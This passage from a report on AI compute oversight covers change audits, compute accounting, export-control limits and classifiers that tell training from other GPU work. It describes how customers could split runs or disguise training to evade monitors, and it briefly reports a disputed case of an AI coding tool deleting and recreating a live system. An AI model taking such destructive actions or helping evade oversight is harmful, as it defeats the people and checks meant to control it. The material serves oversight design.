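Providers normally introduce a change on a few machines first and continue only if those machines stay healthy. This staged rollout limits the damage from a mistake and gives reviewers time to stop the change. Emergency changes often skip the staged rollout, sometimes with the provider's permission.

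Cloudflare (2025), which protects and delivers websites for other companies, described one such case. On 5 December 2025, its engineers began a staged rollout of a fix to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the fix. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off. They made this second change through a system that updates every server within seconds, and the change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of the company's web traffic returned errors until engineers reversed the change 25 minutes later.

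The engineers had followed the standard procedure, so an auditor applying the CCC-08 life-cycle test would probably have found a good reason, a permitted method, a clear log and a quick rollback. The procedure itself was weak because it allowed a worldwide change in one step. The post-incident review was a better place to look for that weakness. A similar outage had occurred on 18 November, and the company had promised changes that it hadn't finished by 5 December.

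Cloudflare completed that work in 2026. Configuration changes to the products that handle customer traffic now normally go out in stages. The company also created backup access routes for 18 key services, because only a handful of people could previously use its break-glass tools. More than 200 staff practised using them in April. Wider access should shorten future outages, but it also gives an auditor more emergency accounts to check.

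A staged rollout can also fail by accident. In Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), a configuration change spread quickly because the checks that should have slowed it down didn't activate. For almost nine hours, customers in two US regions had trouble creating virtual machines and using their reserved capacity. Some low-priority machines got stuck while shutting down, and Google didn't bill customers for them. A list of machines not yet shut down would therefore probably not have matched the bills that night, which could confuse anyone using either to measure a customer's computing. The approved plan for such a change can look safe, so the auditor needs deployment times from several regions to see how fast the change spread.

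Quota changes can spread just as quickly. Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of another outage, on 12 June 2025, in which new quota policy data reached its systems worldwide within seconds. If a provider's quota system works this way, a reviewer who looks at an improper increase the next morning cannot prevent it.

### The odds of finding an improper change

If a provider made 1,200 emergency changes in a year and six were improper, an auditor who picked 25 at random would have only about a 12% chance of including at least one of the six.

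To calculate this, start with the chance of missing all six. The first record picked is proper with probability 1,194/1,200. If it is, the second is proper with probability 1,193/1,199, and so on. Multiplying 25 such fractions gives 0.88, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.12. In general, for N records of which K are improper, a random sample of n includes at least one improper record with probability

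P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When the sample is a small part of the total, 1 − (1 − K/N)^n is a good approximation.

A sample of 60 raises the chance of including an improper change to about 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 470 of the 1,200 records. Even if 100 of the changes were improper, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 11% of the time.

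These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every improper change in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one with a sample of 60 falls to about 14%.

The auditor can do better by concentrating on risky changes. Those that are risky for oversight might include any emergency change that gave one customer more than 500 accelerators, switched off logging, was approved only afterward or stayed in place past its expiry date. If 100 of the 1,200 changes fit that description, the auditor could examine 50 of them and 10 of the other 1,100, choosing at random within each group.

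| Selection | Records examined | Chance of including an improper change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 25 | 12% |
| Random | 60 | 26% |
| Random | About 470 | 95% |
| Risk-based, with five of the six improper changes in the risky group | 60 | 97% |
| Risk-based, with one of the six in the risky group | 60 | 52% |
| Risk-based, with none of the six in the risky group | 60 | 5% |

Risk-based selection works very well if the auditor has correctly guessed what an improper change looks like, but does worse than a random sample of the same size if the guess is completely wrong. A provider that knows the selection rules could also keep each increase just below 500 accelerators, so the auditor should vary the limits from year to year and keep them secret.

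Software can apply simple rules to all 1,200 records, which removes the sampling problem for anything a rule can detect. A script could flag every emergency change where:

- the same person requested and approved it
- nobody signed the ticket before the provider's deadline
- the quota or logging did not return to normal by the expiry date
- no alert on the affected machines came before the ticket
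- the customer received many more accelerators than it had lost

If the records are accurate and four of the six improper changes break at least one rule, the script will flag those four. It may also flag 80 proper changes, and someone has to read every one. The other two improper changes have convincing paperwork, so the auditor still needs a random sample and some judgement to have any chance of finding them.

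### When an automated agent makes the change

Approval rules are generally written for changes that one person requests and another reviews. Automated agents, AI systems that can use software tools on their own, now do part of this work. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports a claim by the head of Vercel, a website hosting company, that coding agents trigger more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from below 3% six months earlier. Many of these deployments are previews that never reach the public, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents change live systems. The article also cites data from 22,000 developers in which the number of code changes accepted without any review rose by 31.3%.

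The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report of a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025, after engineers let an AI tool make changes by itself. The tool reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review its work. Amazon disputes this account, blaming a person's misconfiguration of access rights, and says the problem affected only a cost-tracking service in one region, not computing or AI services. Amazon also says it afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. An auditor would want to test that control whichever account is correct.

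A more cautious arrangement lets the agent investigate and leaves the decision to a person. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at AWS that diagnosed a fault in under 14 minutes on a Sunday night. The engineer on call read its report and replied with one sentence. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its actions, and the team can restrict the rest.

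In a case like this, the ticket would show a human approver, but the agent would have gathered the evidence and recommended the action. The approver may know little beyond what the agent reported. An executive quoted by Forlini said of AI-recommended security patches that the approver "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

Separation of duties is also harder to judge when agents request or approve changes. If one agent requests a quota increase and another approves it, the ticket has two names on it, but both agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake, or one engineer may control both. For an emergency change involving an agent, the ticket should identify the agent and its version, the person responsible for it, the permissions it used and the evidence the approver saw. The auditor can then check whether a person independent of the requester made the decision,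 and whether that person spent long enough on the evidence to have read it.

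## Estimating the size of a training run from provider records

Allocation logs and change tickets can establish which customer held which accelerators and for how long. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for converting those chips and hours into operations. The customer's total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run on those chips, even if nobody knows what the chips were doing.

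### Two formulas

The simplest estimate is an upper bound, which needs only the records a provider keeps for billing:

upper bound = chips × peak speed × time allocated

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, according to its manufacturer. If the provider also recorded how hard the chips worked, it can make a measured estimate:

measured estimate = chips × peak speed × time allocated × utilisation

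Utilisation is the number of operations the chips performed as a share of the number they could have performed at peak speed.

Meta's Llama 3 run, for example, used 16,384 H100s. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster could have performed at most 7.6×10^25 operations in 54 days. If Meta had rented the chips, the provider could have concluded from its allocation records that 16-bit training over those 54 days stayed below California's threshold of 10^26. It could not have ruled out that the training exceeded the European threshold of 10^25, because the chips would have reached that at an average utilisation of only 13%. At 34%, the utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume for a large run, they would have performed about 2.6×10^25 operations.

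If nobody recorded utilisation, a provider can assume an average such as 34%. The resulting estimate is not an upper limit, because an efficient developer may exceed that average. An estimate based on measured utilisation is an upper limit for any one run, since it includes failed attempts, tests and whatever else the customer ran on the same chips.

### Where the errors come from

| Term | Source record | Common error |
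| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Allocation logs and invoices, checked against the equipment inventory | Counting broken nodes as working, or different chip models as identical |
| Peak speed | The manufacturer's specification for that model and number format | Using the speed for the wrong format |
| Time allocated | Start and end times in the scheduler or on the invoice | Treating reserved hours as hours of work |
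| Utilisation | Performance counters or archived telemetry | Using the share of time a chip was busy instead of the share of its peak speed |

The largest error in estimating peak speed can come from the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from a US think tank, explains that fewer bits make the chip faster but usually add calculation errors. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers (FP8) as with 16-bit numbers (FP16). If the Llama 3 cluster had used FP8 throughout, its upper bound would have been 1.5×10^26, and the allocation records could no longer have ruled out that the run passed California's threshold.

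For a true upper bound, the provider has to assume the customer used the chip's fastest number format, but on newer chips this can make the bound very loose. Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers (FP4) as with 8-bit numbers (FP8). In December 2025, IFP judged that frontier laboratories more commonly used FP8 and that most training probably did not yet use FP4. A provider could calculate a total for each format and ask the customer which format it used.

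Some performance counters record operations separately for each number format, which would show which formats a workload used. Heim and colleagues note that providers don't usually collect this much detail about an individual customer, that their terms of service would need to allow it, and that it is difficult on bare-metal machines.

Some of Nvidia's advertised speeds can also be misleading. They are twice the ordinary figure because they apply only when the chip can skip half the calculations, a shortcut most training does not use.

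Idle time can make both formulas overestimate. Suppose a customer reserves 10,000 chips for 90 days but runs jobs on them for only 60. The upper bound is then 50% higher than the most those jobs could have used. The measured estimate is also 50% too high if telemetry software averaged utilisation over only the 60 days when jobs ran and an analyst multiplies that average by all 90. The auditor should check which hours the average covers.

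Confusing busy time with utilisation causes a larger error. If a chip was busy 95% of the time but had 34% utilisation, using the first figure in place of the second would make the estimate 2.8 times too high.

If the customer has switched off its telemetry, the provider can estimate the size of the run from electricity use instead. Power use is not proportional to the number of operations, so Heim and colleagues suggest calibrating the relationship between them for each type of device. A provider could run known jobs on its own H100s, measure the power and use the results to narrow the range of estimates for the customer's machines.

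### Comparing the developer's own count

A developer can calculate the size of a run without any hardware records. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations. If the model uses only some of its weights on each token, the developer counts only those weights.

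The provider normally knows neither number, but a regulator could ask the developer for them and compare the result with the provider's estimate. The provider's figure should be somewhat higher because it includes repeated and abandoned work. If the developer declared 8×10^25 operations and the provider measured 10^26, the difference could easily be innocent, but if the provider measured 3×10^26, the developer would have to explain what the additional operations were for.

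### How many chips it takes to reach 10^26 operations

Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At 34% utilisation, one H100 performs

989×10^12 × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 2.6×10^21 operations

in that time. Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues give around 60,000 H100s for the same threshold, period and utilisation, but don't state a peak speed or show their working. Their figure works out to about 630 trillion operations per second per chip, well below 989 trillion. FP8 can't explain the gap because a faster format would reduce the number of chips. They may have assumed a shorter run, since reaching 10^26 in 60 days would take about 57,000 H100s, which rounds to 60,000, or they may have assumed a slower chip. A provider that reports an estimate to a regulator should include all four inputs so that others can find this kind of discrepancy.

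About 17,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at the same utilisation, far fewer than the number of H100s needed. IFP calculates that 75,000 B200s have about 1.7 times the processing performance of 100,000 H200s. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so one B200 matches about 2.3 H100s.

To rule out a run of that size by the upper bound alone, a provider would have to assume that the chips ran at full speed. It would then need to look more closely at any customer that held more than about 13,000 H100s or 5,700 B200s for 90 days, or half as many if the customer might have trained in FP8.

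### Total processing performance

US export controls use a different unit. Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's peak speed with its number format:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, in 16-bit formats. The result is the same in FP8, because the chip is twice as fast but each number has half as many bits. On a B300, however, FP4 is three times as fast as FP8 and uses half as many bits, so the chip's TPP is 50% higher in FP4.

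The definition is in the technical notes to the control list kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency responsible for export controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a limit of 21,000 TPP for chips that can qualify for case-by-case review for export to China. An independent US laboratory must confirm the stated performance on a sample of chips it chooses. A compute regulator could ask for similar tests of an unfamiliar accelerator, because the peak speed in both formulas otherwise comes from the chip's seller.

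In a November 2026 rule, BIS applied TPP to whole data centres. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an export licence for advanced chips if a data centre will use them to provide companies based in China and certain other countries with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

Dividing 12,000,000 by an H100's TPP gives about 760 chips. For B200s, the limit would be about 335. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform

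760 × 989×10^12 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 2.3×10^24 operations

in 90 days, less than a quarter of the European threshold.

### Limits on capacity and limits on operations

TPP measures capacity, or how fast a group of chips could work, so a customer with 760 H100s has the same TPP after an hour as after a year. An overseer can check a capacity limit from the inventory and allocation records before any job starts, without knowing utilisation. A limit on total operations applies only once the work has accumulated, and the overseer has to estimate utilisation to check it.

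A customer with 2,000 H100s for 30 days would far exceed the capacity limit of 12,000,000 TPP but would perform only about 2×10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. A customer with 750 H100s would stay just under the limit but would pass 10^25 operations if it ran them at the same utilisation for 400 days.

The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (about 101,000 H100s) and set a separate threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. A cluster of 38,000 H100s would have been below the cluster threshold but could have passed the training threshold in 90 days.

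### Splitting a run within one provider

Suppose a developer divides that 38,000-chip run equally among four subsidiaries, each with its own account. Each account would show about 2.5×10^25 operations. The provider can add the four totals together if its customer register links the accounts to the same owner. Heim and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward even when the chips are in different data centres, because one company holds all the records.

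The sum shows how much the owner used but does not prove that the accounts worked on one model. Switch logs that recorded heavy traffic between the four groups for 90 days would suggest that they did.

Resellers make it harder to add up each customer's compute, because the provider's invoices may name only the reseller. If a reseller holds 20,000 chips, the provider can calculate an upper bound on the reseller's total compute, but it needs the reseller's records to divide that total among the reseller's customers.

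The BIS rule also adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay under the limit by putting 700 H100s in each of two linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and advises companies with several sites to assess whether the rule would combine them. The rule would be less effective against a customer that trained a model at one site, then moved the unfinished model to an unconnected site and continued there.

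### Several providers, at once or in turn

Splitting a run among providers is harder to detect. If the developer used 19,000 H100s at each of two providers for 90 days, each provider would record about 5×10^25 operations. If it used all 38,000 at three providers in turn, for 30 days each, each provider would record about 3.3×10^25. No single provider would record a total above 10^26 in either case.

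A developer can run the job at one provider after another without a fast connection between them, by saving a checkpoint and copying it to the next provider. Sending a 10-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes a little over two hours. Providers meter data leaving a cluster and sometimes bill for it, so the transfer could leave a record, but many ordinary customers move files of that size.

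For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. In the three-provider example, the customer's rate at each provider is about 1.3×10^19 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 in 90 days. With a rule based on that rate, the first provider would identify the customer two months before the combined total crossed the threshold.

The same rule would miss the developer that used two providers at once, because each provider would see only half the rate. It would also miss a slower run on 19,000 chips for 180 days at a single provider, though that provider could find the run from its total. An overseer would need the rate, the total and some way to combine the providers' records.

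Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold deters developers from splitting a training run among providers. If the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it. Few companies can supply shares of that size. The argument is weaker for runs just above the threshold, whose developers may have the strongest reason to split. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a run the size of Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26, would need at least six providers, but a run of 1.2×10^26 would need only two.

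*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. The provider would not need to see the customer's code or data. But if each provider warned at 30% of the threshold, a customer could use 29% at each of four providers, reaching 116% in total without triggering a warning.

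An auditor of one provider cannot calculate the total size of a training run split across several providers, because the auditor has no right to read the other providers' logs. Even if the same firm audits more than one of them, its duty of confidentiality would normally prevent it from combining their customer records. The auditor could test whether the provider calculated its own share of the run correctly and sent that figure to the regulator.

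The regulator would then have to add up usage across providers. Each provider could send it a monthly record of the customer's ultimate owner, the chip models, the chip-hours, the utilisation and the dates. All providers would need to identify owners in the same way. The regulator would also have to keep each provider's records from competing providers, because the records would reveal which developers were expanding and how fast. Heim and colleagues suggest a secure way for providers to exchange such information, but warn that the exchange could raise antitrust problems.

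### Training across distant sites

Using several sites at once is technically harder than using them in turn, because in ordinary training the chips exchange updates after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one set of updates is about 2 terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, a link between two sites has to carry about 1.6 trillion bits per second.

Methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo reduce this traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If the sites combined changes every 500 steps, the average traffic in this example would fall to about 3 billion bits per second, which an ordinary data centre connection can carry. With this approach, the model may learn more slowly or end up slightly worse.

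Large developers already train across data centres. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5, which it trained on TPUs at several sites, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it trained in more than one data centre at once. Both companies had fast networks and no reason to hide the work from the data centre operators. Their success is therefore much weaker evidence that a developer could train secretly across several unconnected providers than that it could train openly across well-connected sites.

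Public runs over slower connections have been far smaller. In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on about one trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By the six-operations formula, that took about 6×10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. The methods may have improved in the two years since. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still counted distributed training among the main threats to oversight based on computing power.

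A ban or strict limit could encourage developers to hide large training runs by spreading them across many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres if nobody restricts them, but to become covert and highly distributed if governments prohibit them. They warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. At 34% utilisation, eight such sites with H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. If slow connections reduced utilisation to 20%, the developer would need 13 sites.

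Compute accounting still works at each of these sites, because an H100 performs the same number of operations wherever it sends its updates. But the overseer loses the network evidence that connects the sites. Steady traffic of 3 billion bits per second looks much like a customer's file backup, so the overseer would depend more on knowing who owned each account.

### Developers that own their data centres

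When a developer owns its chips, there is no invoice showing how many it used or for how long. The overseer has to start with purchase records and the equipment inventory, which show how many chips the developer has but not how it used them.

In June 2025, for example, xAI's Colossus fleet had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s, according to IFP, which calculates that the H100s and H200s supplied just over 70% of the computing power. The whole fleet was therefore equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and at 34% utilisation it could have performed 10^26 operations in about 12 days. An outsider could calculate this from the chip counts, but would need xAI's scheduler logs to find out whether the chips were used to train one model, train several or run models for users.

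Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of chip sales and transfers, so that a regulator would not have to rely on the owner for an inventory of chips. They also warn that a developer and provider with shared finances have unusually strong incentives to collude in false reporting. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, where necessary, direct inspections.

Scher and Thiergart describe checking an owner's records by elimination. The owner keeps a register of everything its chips did, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 2.8 million chip-hours at full speed with 16-bit numbers. The owner would have to account convincingly for at least 87% of its chip-hours, or about 93% if it might have trained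 in FP8.

To verify the register, inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs and check that they produce the same results. The owner would not want a rival government or company to see its code, so Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. They concede that building one would be difficult.

When a provider such as Google also trains its own models, an auditor can use outside customers' invoices to calculate how many chips were left for internal use. Suppose such a provider owns 500,000 H100s, bills customers for an average of 380,000 over 90 days and has 15,000 under repair. The other 105,000 are idle or in internal use, and at full speed they could perform about 8×10^26 operations in that time. The provider could understate this remainder by claiming that customers used more chips, but the customers have their own copies of the invoices.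 It could also claim that the chips were idle, which an auditor can test against the electricity records.

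## Telling a training run from other work

Two customers can each use 10^26 operations, one to train a single model and the other to answer users' questions for months. Compute accounting gives the same total for both. To tell them apart without reading their code or data, a provider has to infer what kind of job each is running, which is called workload classification.

### What each kind of work looks like from outside

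Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge general dataset. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, more specialised dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Serving is running a trained model to respond to users' requests, a form of inference. Accelerators also do scientific computing, such as climate simulation.

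| Work | Scale | Steadiness | Traffic between machines | Outside traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months | Nearly constant, apart from faults and restarts | Heavy and regular, across the whole job | Little |
| Fine-tuning | A few chips to thousands, for hours or days | Nearly constant | Like pre-training, in a smaller group | Little |
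| Reinforcement learning | Varies widely | Some chips write text while others update weights | Heavy among the chips that update weights, with regular transfers of new weights to the rest | Little, unless the model uses the internet |
| Serving users | Many separate copies of the model | Rises and falls with demand | Heavy within each copy, light between copies | Constant small requests and replies |
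| Scientific computing | A few chips to thousands | Depends on the program | Often heavy, mostly between machines working on neighbouring parts of the problem | Little |

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to show all four signs in the pre-training row. Scale is the easiest to check, because allocation records already contain it, and it rules out most customers. But it can't distinguish training from serving at a large developer, which may do both on tens of thousands of chips.

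A customer that uses a model to summarise a billion stored documents keeps its chips busy day and night with little outside traffic, much like a training run, so steady use can be mistaken for training. The traffic between machines differs because each copy of the model can work through its own documents alone, whereas the chips in an ordinary training run have to combine their updates after every step. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes training as tightly coupled and hard to relocate, and serving as more distributed but tied to places near users.

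Scientific simulations also exchange data constantly, so heavy traffic doesn't prove that a job involves AI. Many simulations use 64-bit numbers, which AI training rarely needs, and a provider that collected detailed performance counters could see the difference.

### Four steps to a classification

Heim and colleagues set out a process that a provider could follow:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. The list may be short, because providers tend to specialise.
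2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and stores the readings with a label for each job. Providers with similar hardware could pool their data.
3. It sets thresholds that separate the kinds of work, or trains a machine-learning classifier to do so, and tests the result on the labelled data.
4. It verifies the identity of any customer who wants or already uses a listed configuration, collects a declaration of the intended use, and checks the declaration against the classifier's result. Staff follow up unclear cases.

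The second step is expensive at full scale, so few providers would run a 20,000-chip training job just to label it. They could instead label jobs run by their own AI teams or by customers who agree. An auditor could test the third step by withholding some labelled jobs from the people who build the classifier, then measuring its accuracy on those jobs.

A customer declaration makes classification easier because it gives the provider one specific claim to test. Suppose a customer says it will use 20,000 chips to serve users. If the chips are as busy at 4 a.m. as during the day, exchange data across the whole group every few seconds and send almost no data outside it, the provider has good reason to ask for an explanation, even if it can't tell exactly what the job is.

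### What the 95% figure measured

Papers on compute governance often cite an accuracy of 95% for workload classification, but the experiments behind that figure didn't test whether a job was training.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on an MIT cluster whose GPU machines each had two Nvidia V100s. The researchers ran the jobs themselves, and every job was AI training. The jobs covered ten families of neural network, mostly for analysing images, with 26 variants in total.

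The task was to name the variant from about 60 seconds of seven GPU readings: how busy the chip and its memory were, free and used memory, chip and memory temperature, and power. The best baseline was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It reduced the minute to 28 numbers describing how much each reading varied and how closely each pair moved together. It named the right variant 93.02% of the time with a minute from the middle of the job, but only 81.80% with the first minute, possibly because loading data looks much the same whatever the model.

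*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) raised the accuracy on the same dataset to above 95% by summarising each job from start to finish instead of taking a short extract.

Both results measure how well a classifier tells one training job from another. The labelled data contained no serving or scientific jobs, so labelling every job "training" would always have been correct. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the 95% as the accuracy of "identifying AI training", and Rahman and Tajdari cite Tang and colleagues as evidence that classifiers can separate AI from non-AI work. Heim and colleagues describe the task more accurately as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures.

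The 95% may also be too high for the task Weiss and colleagues tested. Many of the 3,430 jobs used several GPUs, and they divided the resulting 19,481 sets of readings by GPU. Readings from one GPU could therefore help train the classifier while readings from another GPU in the same job helped test it.

Still, random guessing among 26 variants would be right only about 4% of the time, so a few coarse readings carry a lot of information. This may worry customers, because readings that contain no code or data can still reveal something about a model's design.

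### Tests that included other kinds of work

Rahman and Tajdari ran the most direct test of whether a regulator could tell training from other work. They recorded 867 runs of AI training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, including simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The GPUs ranged from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. A random forest using nine standard GPU readings in 30-second windows distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed 1.1% of the training windows and wrongly classified 3.06% of the others as training.

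The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware if its training data were varied enough. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy stayed above 99%. But a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often did worse than a coin toss on data-centre chips. A provider that adds a new chip every year would therefore want labelled data from many kinds of hardware.

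Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

The probe works because training repeats a distinctive cycle. In the forward pass, the chip runs data through the model. In the backward pass, it calculates how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computing. It then updates the weights. Serving needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update stands out most, because memory speed limits the chip during that phase and the chip's power draw briefly dips.

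On a large cluster the chips go through this cycle together, so the whole building's power draw may rise and fall about once a second. In simulations of a data centre's power meter, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. The researchers had to assume how strongly power draw fluctuates during serving, so the result on a real site could be better or worse.

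None of these tests used a real cluster of thousands of chips. The largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments had eight GPUs. Large providers have the data for a better test, because they know what their own AI teams were running.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs in a year, five of which are training runs that customers must report by law. Suppose also that a classifier is right 95% of the time on both reportable runs and other jobs. On average, it would flag 4.75 of the five reportable runs and about 50 of the other 995 jobs, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

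In general,

share of flags that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of jobs that are reportable, d is the share of those that the classifier detects, and f is the share of innocent jobs that it flags by mistake.

| Jobs examined | Error rates | Reportable jobs flagged | Innocent jobs flagged | Correct flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000, five reportable | 5% on both kinds | 4.75 | 49.75 | 9% |
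| 1,000, five reportable | Rahman and Tajdari's | 4.9 | 30.4 | 14% |
| 1,000, five reportable | 1% on both kinds | 4.95 | 9.95 | 33% |
| The 50 largest, five reportable | 5% on both kinds | 4.75 | 2.25 | 68% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's own tests, 97% of the classifier's flags were correct, largely because training made up 62% of the runs. At a provider where reportable runs are rare, a much smaller share of its flags would be correct.

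The last row shows why Heim and colleagues put the list of hardware configurations first. Ignoring every job too small to matter improves the result far more than reducing the error rate from 5% to 1%. But the filter must be loose enough to keep all five reportable runs, including any that a customer has split between accounts.

Checking a job repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an innocent site would have about a 94% chance of at least one that day. Kimpson and colleagues instead add up the evidence from successive periods and raise an alarm only when the total is strong enough. In their simulations, this reduced false alarms to roughly one innocent day in a thousand.

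A compliance officer could handle about 55 flags a year, or roughly one a week, by asking each customer for a declaration or further evidence. But sending every flag straight to a regulator would put about 50 innocent customers a year under suspicion. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for this reason.

### Customers who disguise their jobs

A customer that wants to hide a training run can change how the job runs. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained their classifier after each round. Some disguises reduced the load on the chip or its memory, some imitated other kinds of work, and some mixed training with inference.

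The classifier reliably detected a disguise once it had been trained on examples of it. On families of disguise it had not been trained on, its accuracy averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% including attackers who had a copy of an earlier classifier. Its detection rates against those attackers ranged from 43% to 87%. The original reports 98.2% as the accuracy across all runs, though Gargiulo and Kulp quote it as the average for unseen disguises.

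Disguised jobs on several GPUs were easier to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. But none of their nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have picked up its indirect effects.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested their power probe against four disguises. For each disguise, they used a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during the weight update raised the last figure to at least 98%. They added this rule specifically to catch the fourth disguise, so the improvement is weaker evidence that the method would catch new ones.

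Disguising a training run also slows it down. The four disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a customer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same work. If the slowdown were the same on a large cluster, a run that normally took 38,000 H100s for 90 days would need between 53,000 and 124,000 of them to finish in the same time. The disguise might hide the kind of work, but it would increase the customer's total in the allocation records.

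Only one of the eight disguises in the simulated data centre hid much from Kimpson and colleagues' detector. The most effective form of that disguise hid 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of the runs when given a full day of monitoring. In a small experiment on a real GPU, the disguise also increased the computing needed to train the model to the same level by 93%. The extra computing might deter a company racing its competitors but not a government with a secret programme.

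### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning can look like serving even when the customer is not hiding anything, because the model generates text as part of its training. In mathematics training, for example, it might generate 64 solutions to each problem. A program checks the answers, and the training software then updates the weights. Generating the solutions needs only the forward pass, and developers often do it on separate machines with the same software they use for serving.

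Suppose a developer uses 30,000 chips to write solutions and 8,000 to update the weights. A system that classifies each machine separately might label the first group as serving and count only the second as training. If the law counts both groups, the provider would report about a fifth of the true total.

The provider can reduce this error by first grouping machines that exchange data and then classifying them. The 30,000 chips would get few or no requests from outside users, and they would receive new weights from the other group every few minutes or hours, whereas chips that serve the public may keep the same weights for weeks. Classification would be harder if a developer trains continuously on conversations with real users, since the same chips could be serving the public and producing training data.

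Existing tests provide little evidence on whether classifiers can recognize reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of their 867 training runs has no category for it, and the training that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was fine-tuning. In both studies, training was hardest to detect when it was disguised by mixing small amounts of it into a lot of inference. A reinforcement learning job can have much the same mixture without any attempt at disguise, so it may also be difficult for a classifier to detect.

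### Checking only whether work matches the declaration

Kimpson built a monitor around a current sensor. It learns only what permitted work looks like, so it doesn't have to recognise every way of disguising training. In the test, permitted work was an idle GPU or a GPU serving a model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training inside declared serving, the monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

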